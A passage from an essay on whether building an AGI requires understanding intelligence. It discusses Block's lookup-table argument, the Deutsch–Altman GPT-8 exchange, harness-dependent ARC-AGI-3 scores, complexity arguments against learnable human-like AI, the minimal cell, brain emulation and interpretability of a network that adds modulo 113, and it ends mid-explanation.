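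Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour isn't intelligent. He doesn't require an intelligent machine to work like a brain. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made good films, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked quite differently from ours.

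One could object that Block is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His moves are brilliant, but nobody who learns his method will credit him with them. So our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead us about the performer's intelligence.

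The lookup machine is a problem for any definition of AGI based on the range of work a machine can do. Block argues that a robot could in principle work the same way, using a table that covers everything it could see and every movement it could make. Such a robot would meet the definition, but its makers would have needed only patience and good judgement about what sounds sensible, not a theory of intelligence. Anyone who thinks behaviour is enough to make a machine an AGI must therefore accept that people could build one without understanding intelligence at all.

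Anyone who thinks intelligent behavior isn't enough has to say what is wrong with the machine's internal workings. Block says they lack "richness", which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he wishes he could say more. A theory of general intelligence would fill that gap, but then we would need at least part of that theory before we could be sure we had an AGI.

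### The size of the table

Even a short conversation needs an impossibly large table. Take 100 words, which is less than a minute of speech, from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each word can be any of the 10,000, so the number of entries is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Nearly all of these are gibberish, and the team would throw them out. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain, far more than there are atoms to store them with. Block himself estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour of 100 sentences. He also describes a smaller machine, for which the team writes just one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of branches depends only on what the judge says. If half of the 100 words are the judge's, that machine still needs up to 10²⁰⁰ branches.

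Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject the definition without knowing what life is.

This argument works well against defining intelligence as behaviour, but it hardly weakens the use of behaviour as evidence of intelligence. No such table could exist, so a real machine that answers arbitrary questions sensibly must be doing something other than looking the answers up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of the argument in 1978, wanted to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this definition supports his point, because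 it includes a condition on how the machine works. He adds that human brains may not avoid the exponential growth either, and may only put it off for long enough.

He also thinks that a computer that worked out your replies by simulating every particle in your body would probably not be intelligent, even though it needn't involve a combinatorial explosion. He admits that his case is incomplete. It is much less convincing than his case against the table, because the simulation would go through a counterpart of every step in your thinking. Deutsch's argument from universality implies that the simulation would be intelligent.

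Examiners have more reason to worry about a hybrid that Block mentions in passing, which combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Most people get bored or ramble in a long test, so the hybrid might do as well as they do. A network trained on much of what people have written could partly work this way. Examiners can best guard against this by asking for something that nobody has written down.

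### Deutsch, Altman and GPT-8

Deutsch's writing gives a way to exclude the lookup machine. If nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, the lookup machine isn't an AGI, because its initial state lists everything it will ever say. But many unintelligent programs are also impossible to predict without running them, so meeting this condition doesn't show that a program is an AGI.

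In a 2019 essay, David Deutsch expresses little faith in tests for AGI. We can score a chess program because it has a fixed goal, but an AGI could learn to win at chess and then choose not to, give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent a different game. It could also refuse to show that it can do any of this. Deutsch writes that there is "no fixed, testable criterion" of success for its outputs. On this view, a machine that fails a test may still be an AGI. Yet he also agrees with Turing that "we'll know an AGI when we see one".

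On 24 September 2025, David Deutsch accepted an example of what would persuade him that a machine was an AGI. Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes the occasion. Sam Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. Mathias Döpfner, who runs the company, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch, its author, live from Oxford.

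Building on Deutsch's mention of Einstein and general relativity, Altman asked him to suppose that in a few years a language model called GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity, the theory physicists want in order to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him as adding that the model "could tell you its story of how it did it", including the problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on that one. Altman said it would still look like just the output of a language model. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

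Windows Central describes this as agreement on a definitive test, which is probably too strong. In Telecomlive's headline, Altman asks whether it would be enough to convince Deutsch, and people can be convinced by evidence without accepting it as a definition. The story was clearly important to Deutsch, though. The Decoder quotes him saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story."

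Windows Central also objects that a machine could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This is fair if AGI means the ability to do the full range of intellectual work. It has less force against Deutsch, who thinks that anything able to create explanations is a universal explainer, which could in principle explain whatever can be explained. On his view, one real explanation would therefore be enough to show that a machine is an AGI.

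Altman's test rules out the lookup machine, because nobody could have stored an answer that wasn't yet known. The story of the discovery is easier to fake, since a model trained on scientists' memoirs could write a believable one that had little to do with what happened inside it. People also misremember how they got their ideas, but a historian can compare Einstein's recollections with his letters and notebooks, and investigators would want similar records from GPT-8. They would also have to decide whether the physics was right, which Altman assumes. Physicists have had candidate theories of quantum gravity for decades and have found them extremely hard to test.

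Deutsch's answer doesn't conflict with his demand for a theory that identifies intelligent programs without running them, although somebody would have to run GPT-8 for it to tell its story. The theory is needed to build an AGI, while the story is a way of recognising one. Sailors could recognise scurvy for centuries without knowing what caused it or what to put in a pill to treat it. Deutsch made much the same distinction in 2019, when he wrote that our partial ability to recognise success "won't help in creating the successful program".

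The answer is harder to reconcile with his claim that a theory must come first. GPT-8 would presumably be a trained network, like its predecessors, and he has said that training a program to meet a testable objective won't produce an AGI. If GPT-8 convinced him, he would have to conclude either that OpenAI had found the missing theory or that nobody had needed it. A follower of Popper should welcome this, because it means that evidence could count against his view.

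### One model, two scores

Quantum gravity is impractical as a test, so testers use smaller problems that are new to the machine. The latest of the ARC tests, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve every game. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs.

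In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on this test with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. A language model takes in and produces text, and by itself it retains nothing between requests. The harness has to send it the state of the game, pass its move back, and determine how much of the earlier turns it can see.

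ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it got long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering.

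| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out. It also points out that a widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had itself printed the comparison without mentioning the harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

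OpenAI had been arguing since July that the official harness hid what its models could do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the increase to retaining reasoning and condensing conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. When OpenAI launched Astra, it claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test could measure almost no further improvement. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports an even larger effect, with its own harness raising the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent. This result deserves more caution than ARC Prize's figures because the vendor is reporting on its own product.

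Which score describes Astra depends on whether memory is part of intelligence or a piece of equipment. People who play these games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A model that keeps only its notes is more like a patient with amnesia who relies on a diary, so it seems unfair to compare it with people whose memory works. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should solve the games under the Standard conditions, where it gets all the information it needs and has to decide what to write down. But many intelligent people would do badly with only a diary, so failing under those conditions doesn't show a lack of general intelligence.

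A harness that contained the rules of the games would be cheating, much as Block's programmers supply all of his machine's intelligence. The Provider Adapter harness, as ARC Prize describes it, only manages memory. So 99.9 per cent is probably the better estimate of what Astra can do as people use it, and 62.7 per cent is better for comparing it with other companies' models. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program to track moving guards. ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such tools.

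With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says this surprised it, because before launch it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It calls the result a major milestone but says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard, though it could look that way. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a lot of human work has neither. A machine may therefore still lack some human abilities even if it can learn the games, although one that can't learn a game ordinary people pick up in a few minutes is missing something.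 ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which is much closer to what Deutsch has in mind.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Four academics at the University of California San Diego had already answered yes, several months before Astra. In a Comment for *Nature* early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the data scientist David Danks argued that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They wanted to judge machines as we judge each other, without a single decisive test. Johnson, in an account for the university, describes their three levels of evidence:

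- ordinary literacy and conversation, as in the Turing test;
- expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They argued that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that very few people reach the third. In a Turing test at the same university in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The four also rejected several common objections, including that language models make things up and that they have no bodies. They replied that people have false memories too, and that nobody thought Stephen Hawking less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

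*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the Comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chen and his colleagues set the standard at what one person can do, since somebody who has never learned calculus or a second language is still generally intelligent. But if an AGI is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, it has to match a whole population. A machine could easily reach the lower standard years before the higher one, so some of the people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may only be using different standards.

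In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a more basic objection. He thinks engineers built language models to produce the signs by which we recognise thought, so using those signs to show that the models think is circular. If a model passes the bar exam, he would conclude only that it behaves as if it knows the law. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, because a company can train a model to sound human. It is weaker where success doesn't depend on impressing anybody. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same is true of a machine that behaves as if it can prove theorems, if the proofs are valid.

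In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) looks at how the machine works instead. He says we don't fully know how human minds work, but we do know that language models use statistics to predict the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism explains their behaviour, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for what the machine does.

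No machine could meet that condition, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. Deutsch's AGI, written by people who understood exactly why it worked, would fail it. Vannacci also treats predicting text as a complete mechanism, when it is the task the model was trained to do, and many different internal methods could accomplish it. Block's argument is better because he looked inside his machine and found something plainly too simple to be intelligent. Vannacci would need to find something comparable in a language model, and knowing what the model was trained to predict isn't enough.

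Chen and his colleagues probably have the stronger argument in these exchanges, at least if the machine is held to the standard of a single person. If they are right, building a generally intelligent machine didn't require a theory of general intelligence, because one of the four denies that anybody had one. "We have built highly capable systems," Bergen told Johnson, "but we do not understand why we were successful."

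## Building things without understanding them

Bergen's remark would puzzle many cognitive scientists, because their field has long treated building a thing as a way of explaining it. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij) quotes Daniel Dennett's description of reverse engineering as proving, "through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works."

Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, named this attitude makeism. It starts from computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation or that we can understand it as one. Makeists think that some or all of these claims follow:

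- People can make cognition, or remake it, in a computer.
- Once they have made it, they can explain it.
- They can't explain it unless they make it.

According to van Rooij and colleagues, every makeist holds that making is enough for explaining, and some also hold that it is necessary. Dennett's remark expresses the view that making is enough, the converse of Feynman's and Deutsch's slogans. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, whom Guest and colleagues also quote, says making is necessary. He thinks we can be sure we understand a mechanism only if we replicate it in a different medium. Deutsch's test is milder, at least in the version with "can't", because it requires only that somebody be able to write the program.

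Van Rooij and her colleagues are computationalists themselves, but they don't think any of this follows. They point out that people can learn a lot about cognition from mathematics without building anything. Suppose a theory says that we plan a day by comparing every possible combination of 40 optional errands. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, which is too many for a brain to compare in the time people take to plan a day, so the theory needs revising.

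They mainly argue against the claim that people can make cognition at all. If they are right, makeism is hopeless as a research strategy, but it would still be an open question whether making a mind would explain it.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

The attack takes the form of a theorem about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that somebody might display in it. The examples come from a distribution 𝒟, which says how likely each pair is. Ingenia must find a program A, no more than K bits long, for which

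Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation, and the fraction is what A would score by picking behaviours at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them, random picking scores 1 per cent, and A has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Ingenia's method can also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than a fixed power of n.

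This is a very low bar, and van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia several other advantages. The data contain no errors or bias, any learning method is allowed, including those nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists. They prove that the problem is still intractable. Specifically, it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. If the work doubled with each extra bit, a situation described by 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

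The proof borrows a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Somebody supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Suppose Ingenia did have a fast learning method. Then anyone could solve Hirahara's problem quickly:

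1. Feed the method labelled strings in place of situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this enough times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats the coin, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the method will soon find one that beats the coin, and otherwise it will find none. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly. But that problem has no fast solution, so Ingenia can't have a fast method.

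Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They apply the same reasoning to large parts of cognition, such as language, because if engineers could tractably model and combine the parts, they could tractably model the whole.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof's weak point is the meaning of 𝒟. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows it to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail completely on Hirahara's labelled strings. Nobody could then use it to solve Hirahara's problem, so there would be no contradiction. Legg's theorem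 about prediction had a similar limitation, since it required a predictor to cope with sequences constructed to defeat it.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, but networks have been doing it since 2012. Even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable, though it takes only an average of the pixel values.

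Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also have inductive biases, or built-in leanings towards some patterns over others, and a bias that suits the subject can make an otherwise hopeless search easy.

One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose results look random to everyone else, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts this, because we have limited working memory and need pen and paper for anything long. Learning may be much easier if the data include what people wrote down, and the problem becomes artificial if they don't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but we learn nothing interesting about people from that. A sound proof would need a precise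 mathematical account of what counts as human-like, which nobody has.

He claims only that van Rooij and her colleagues haven't proved human-like AI infeasible, not that he has proved it feasible. He seems to be right. Children also pose a problem for their conclusion, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, from limited and messy examples, presumably because they inherit suitable biases. Even a repaired proof might not matter much to AGI, since a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work without behaving like a human.

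Van Rooij and Guest have since given the claim that "AI systems cannot scale" as one reason not to treat AI systems as theories. Guerzhoy's objection applies to this claim too, to the extent that it depends on the theorem. Another of their reasons, that prediction isn't explanation, doesn't depend on the theorem and would apply even to a machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly.

Whether making brings understanding is also something we can check now, without waiting for an AGI, by looking at how people make things they didn't design. Guest and colleagues use the example of porcelain. Europeans bought it from China for centuries before they could make it, although governments sent spies and potters tried glass, soapstone and animal bones. In 1708 an alchemist in Saxony, Johann Böttger, finally produced the hard kind. In their formal version of the search, there is a set of possible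 ingredients I, a class of methods, and a target substance T. The potter needs a selection of ingredients I′ and a method m such that

m(I′) ≈ T

where ≈ means that the product has all the properties of the target that matter. The potter doesn't have to know why firing makes the mixture white and translucent. In 1794 Josiah Spode produced a third sort of porcelain with ash from cattle bones, so a good imitation needn't even have the original's recipe.

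### A cell with 149 mysteries

Biologists have also built a working genome without knowing what many of its genes did. In 2010, Craig Venter's team synthesized a genome over a million letters long, copying nearly all of it from a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*. The few parts the team made up included its version of Feynman's line about building and understanding. At one stage, a single missing letter in an essential gene kept the cells from living. The team tracked it down by swapping synthetic stretches of DNA for natural ones until something grew, which is roughly how Lazebnik's biologists would fix a radio.

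They then tried to find out how few genes a cell could manage with. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Clyde Hutchison and colleagues (2016) report that their first design, which relied mainly on what molecular biologists already knew, failed to produce a living cell. They went back to breaking genes at random, by letting short pieces of DNA insert themselves into the genome, and watched which cells could still grow. They found many genes that a cell can survive without but needs to grow at a reasonable rate. They also found pairs of genes that do the same job. A cell can lose either gene but not both, so each looks dispensable when tested alone.

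The team divided the genome into eight segments and tested a shortened version of each with the other seven at full length, so that they could trace any failure to one segment. Three rounds of designing, building and testing led to JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes and about 531,000 letters. Its genome is smaller than that of any known natural organism that can grow on its own in the laboratory. The team had tried to remove everything unnecessary, but when they published, the functions of 149 of the remaining genes, nearly a third, were unknown or known only in very general terms, such as that a gene's product carries something across the membrane.

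The team did understand a good deal about the other two thirds of the genes. It also put the genome into an existing bacterium, which supplied the membrane and all the machinery for reading DNA, so it didn't build a whole cell. But those 149 genes are still a problem for anyone who believes that making a thing is enough to explain it.

Biologists have learned much more since, mostly by studying the cell after it was working. In 2019 Marian Breuer and colleagues mapped nearly all the chemical reactions in a slightly larger relative, JCVI-syn3A, and this and other work reduced the number of genes with unknown functions to about 90. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues investigated why JCVI-syn3.0 divides into cells of wildly different shapes and sizes, and found that putting back seven genes restored normal division. Two of the seven were well-known division genes, but the exact jobs of the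 other five were unclear, so the team could only partly explain why the repair worked. By 2022 Zane Thornburg and colleagues had a computer model of JCVI-syn3A's growth over a whole cell cycle.

The failed first design was probably as informative as the cell that lived, because it tested the team's theory of what a cell needs and showed that the theory was missing something.

### Copying a brain

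*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes an equivalent route for minds. Researchers would scan a brain in very fine detail, convert the scan into a model of its neurons and connections, and run the model on a computer. The paper's central claim is that they could do this without a theory of thought, as long as they had a complete record of the parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. In the same way, a careful clerk can copy a letter in Hungarian without knowing the language.

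A clerk copying a text they can't read still knows what an alphabet is, and so copies the accents and ignores the coffee stains. Researchers trying to emulate a brain are less sure which details matter. Neurons contain thousands of kinds of protein and respond to chemicals that drift between cells. A model that included everything would be too slow to run, but a simpler one might omit something essential. Choosing what to include seems to require some theory of how brains work, though it could be a theory of neurons rather than of intelligence.

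Nobody has built an emulation that does everything the worm *C. elegans* does, even though it has only 302 neurons and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't show how strongly one affects another, and it doesn't always show whether one excites or inhibits another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the rest. The signals often didn't spread as expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach neurons they aren't directly connected to.

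Researchers can sometimes fill in missing numbers by assuming what a circuit is for. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 with part of the fruit fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring from anatomical data, then trained the unknown connection strengths so that the network could detect motion. The trained network predicted the responses of many cell types in real flies. This method depends on knowing that this part of the brain detects motion, which in Marr's terms is knowledge at the computational level. Nobody could write down what a whole human brain does in the same way without something like a theory of intelligence, though better measurements might make that step unnecessary.

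Brain emulation has got roughly as far as flies. In 2024 a large consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a deliberately simple model of the whole brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025. That year another consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume, so emulating a person is still a remote prospect.

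The makers of a working brain emulation could pause it, record every cell, and run the same second again with one neuron switched off. Jonas and Kording could do the same with the transistors in their simulated chip, but this didn't lead them to the adder, the circuit that adds numbers.

### Evolving a mind

Brain emulation at least has an original to copy, but an evolutionary search starts with only a way of scoring candidates, and it can produce designs quite unlike an engineer's. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a low tone from a high one, on a chip whose wiring a computer could rearrange. The circuit used 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, and after a few thousand generations it did the task perfectly. Thompson then found that some cells with no connected path to the output were necessary, and that the circuit worked less well when he moved it to another part of the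 same chip. Evolution had evidently made use of physical quirks of the silicon. He and Paul Layzell later worked out much of how the circuit operated, but even for such a simple device this took a separate research project.

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune proposes building general AI this way, with an algorithm that would search for network designs and ways of learning, and generate the environments in which the networks learn. He thinks this approach is more likely than hand assembly to produce general AI first, though he is highly uncertain. One of his reasons is that learned methods have repeatedly replaced hand-built ones, a history Sutton also draws on.

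Clune doubts that anyone would understand the resulting machine, so he thinks people would still want to build a general AI by hand. His search could help them, because different runs would probably produce quite different intelligences, and comparing these might show what is necessary for intelligence, what can vary and what is incidental. He cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who complained that we have only one evolving system to study and would have to look at artificial ones to learn what is true of evolution in general. A single AGI would leave the study of intelligence in nearly the same position, because we would have only two kinds of intelligence to compare.

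Building an AGI by hand may produce less understanding than Clune suggests. He lists dozens of likely building blocks, many of them opaque learning systems, and warns that a version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. A team could try combinations until the machine worked, and be able to label every component, but still not know why this arrangement succeeded when many similar ones had failed.

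### Uphill and downhill

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg made the best case for building in his short book *Vehicles* (1984). He asks the reader to imagine a small cart with a light sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor makes the motor on its own side run faster when the light is brighter. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor gets more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swerves right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed so that each sensor drives the opposite motor, the right wheel speeds up instead, and the cart turns towards the lamp and charges into it. Someone watching might say that the first cart is afraid of the light and the second hates it, and guess at all sorts of machinery for recognising lamps.

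It's easier to invent a mechanism and see what it does than to watch behaviour and infer the mechanism. Braitenberg calls this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention." One reason is that many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Another is that people who analyse a thing from outside tend to think it more complicated than it is, a mistake that whoever wired the carts won't make.

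Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes a proof by Patricia Rich and colleagues about a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has data on a cognitive system and must find a function or an algorithm, within a length limit, that would account for the data. This task is also intractable, even if the data include some of the system's inner workings. Guerzhoy's caution applies here, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases that come up in practice. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that inferring mechanisms from behaviour is hard.

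But Braitenberg's inventor picks the wiring first and accepts whatever the cart does, while the makers of an AGI have to start from the behaviour they want and find a mechanism that produces it. That is as hard for them as for anyone else. Training and evolution can find the mechanism for them, but once the machine works, its makers are in much the same position as the person watching the carts, except that they can look inside.

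Being able to look inside a working system is a big advantage, and even critics of makeism accept that working models are useful. Van Rooij and colleagues discuss Wendy Lehnert, who argued in 1977 that experimental psychologists could hardly design an experiment to explain how people answer "What's your name?" A programmer can write down a proposed process, run it and see where it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that such failures are informative, and that a simulation can show that a mechanism could produce some behaviour. They object when people assume from this that the real mind works the same way.

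Lehnert's programmer learns something because the program can show that a proposed process is wrong. Böttger had a kiln and a list of ingredients but no such proposal, so when a batch cracked he learned only that the recipe was bad. To understand what they make, builders also need a claim about why it should work, specific enough that a failure would count against it. If the machine came from copying or search, its makers have to find that claim afterwards by taking the machine apart, then test it by predicting what a change will do before they make it. Braitenberg could have predicted which way the cart would turn before he crossed the wires. For a theory of intelligence in general, the makers would also need to test the same claim on machines built in different ways, since it might otherwise describe only a quirk of their own machine, like those in Thompson's chip.

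## What the makers of trained networks know about them

The makers of a trained network can print out every weight, so they can look inside it far more easily than Thompson could look inside his chip. A small network illustrates what else they know. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the total reaches it, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock face work the same way with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

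Before training could start, people had to choose four things:

- The architecture. They used a small transformer that turns each number into a list of 128 values, mixes the two lists in a step called attention, passes the result through 512 simple units called neurons, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers.
- The data. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network saw 30 per cent of them with the right answers.
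- The objective. A quantity called the loss is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability, and training tries to reduce it.
- The update rule. In each round, the training program works out which way to nudge every weight to reduce the loss, and also shrinks every weight a little.

If θ is a weight and g is the direction and size of the nudge (after some smoothing), the update rule here was roughly

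new θ = θ − 0.001 × (g + θ)

Training started with random numbers and applied this rule for 40,000 rounds to set more than 200,000 weights. Nobody chose any of the weights, and the training program contains no instructions for adding.

The makers of a large language model make the same kinds of choices. They pick a transformer with billions of weights, a vast amount of text, the objective of predicting the next piece of text, and an update rule. Later they train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with rewards. This takes a lot of skill, but that skill is still mostly knowledge of the training procedure.

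In the 1950 paper where he proposed educating a child machine, Alan Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

People in the field now tend to compare the work to gardening. A gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis, but can't predict where each leaf will grow. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei credits Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, with the remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Yudkowsky and Soares use the same image in their book, which has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted".

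Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, so Amodei goes too far when he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The makers of a network are unusual in having a complete record of the thing they can't explain.

### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017, machine-learning researchers argued in public about whether this ignorance matters. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, received an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had found useful ways to make glass and dye cloth, but he didn't want systems that affect health care and public debate to rest on alchemy.

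One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through a network during training. Engineers used it widely because it sped up training. Its inventors thought it worked by steadying the inputs to each layer, which otherwise keep shifting as earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that nobody had established this. The next year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested this explanation by adding noise right after the rescaling, which made the inputs shift a lot. The networks still trained well. Engineers had apparently used the technique successfully for three years with the wrong explanation of why it worked.

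Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers have almost always built things before there was a theory to explain them, as with the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He also pointed out that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, partly because the theory was poor.

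LeCun is right about steam. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. But in all of LeCun's examples, people built something that worked before they had the theory of it, so the examples don't support the idea that makers understand what they make. He and Rahimi disagreed about whether engineers should worry about building things without a theory, and neither claimed that the theory of neural networks already existed.

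### Adding on a circle

After training the network that adds modulo 113, Nanda examined how it works. He found that it represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotating around it. Unlike the engineers in Yudkowsky's "Artificial Addition", everyone involved already knew what addition is, but nobody had programmed the network to use this method.

The network uses several circles, each divided into 113 steps of about 3.19 degrees. Each circle has a frequency k, and the network puts the number n at k × n steps round it. For the sum 100 + 50, the circle with k = 14 has 100 at 1,400 steps and 50 at 700 steps.

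1. The number 100 goes to 14 × 100 = 1,400 steps, which is twelve full turns and 44 steps, or 140.2 degrees. The number 50 goes to 700 steps, which is six full turns and 22 steps, or 70.1 degrees. Call these angles A and B. The network stores their cosines and sines, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for A, and 0.341 and 0.940 for B.
2. It then gets the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two identities that many people meet at school:

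   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B ≈ −0.864

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B ≈ −0.504

   These belong to the point 66 steps round.
3. Every possible answer c also has a place on the circle, at an angle C. The network scores it by
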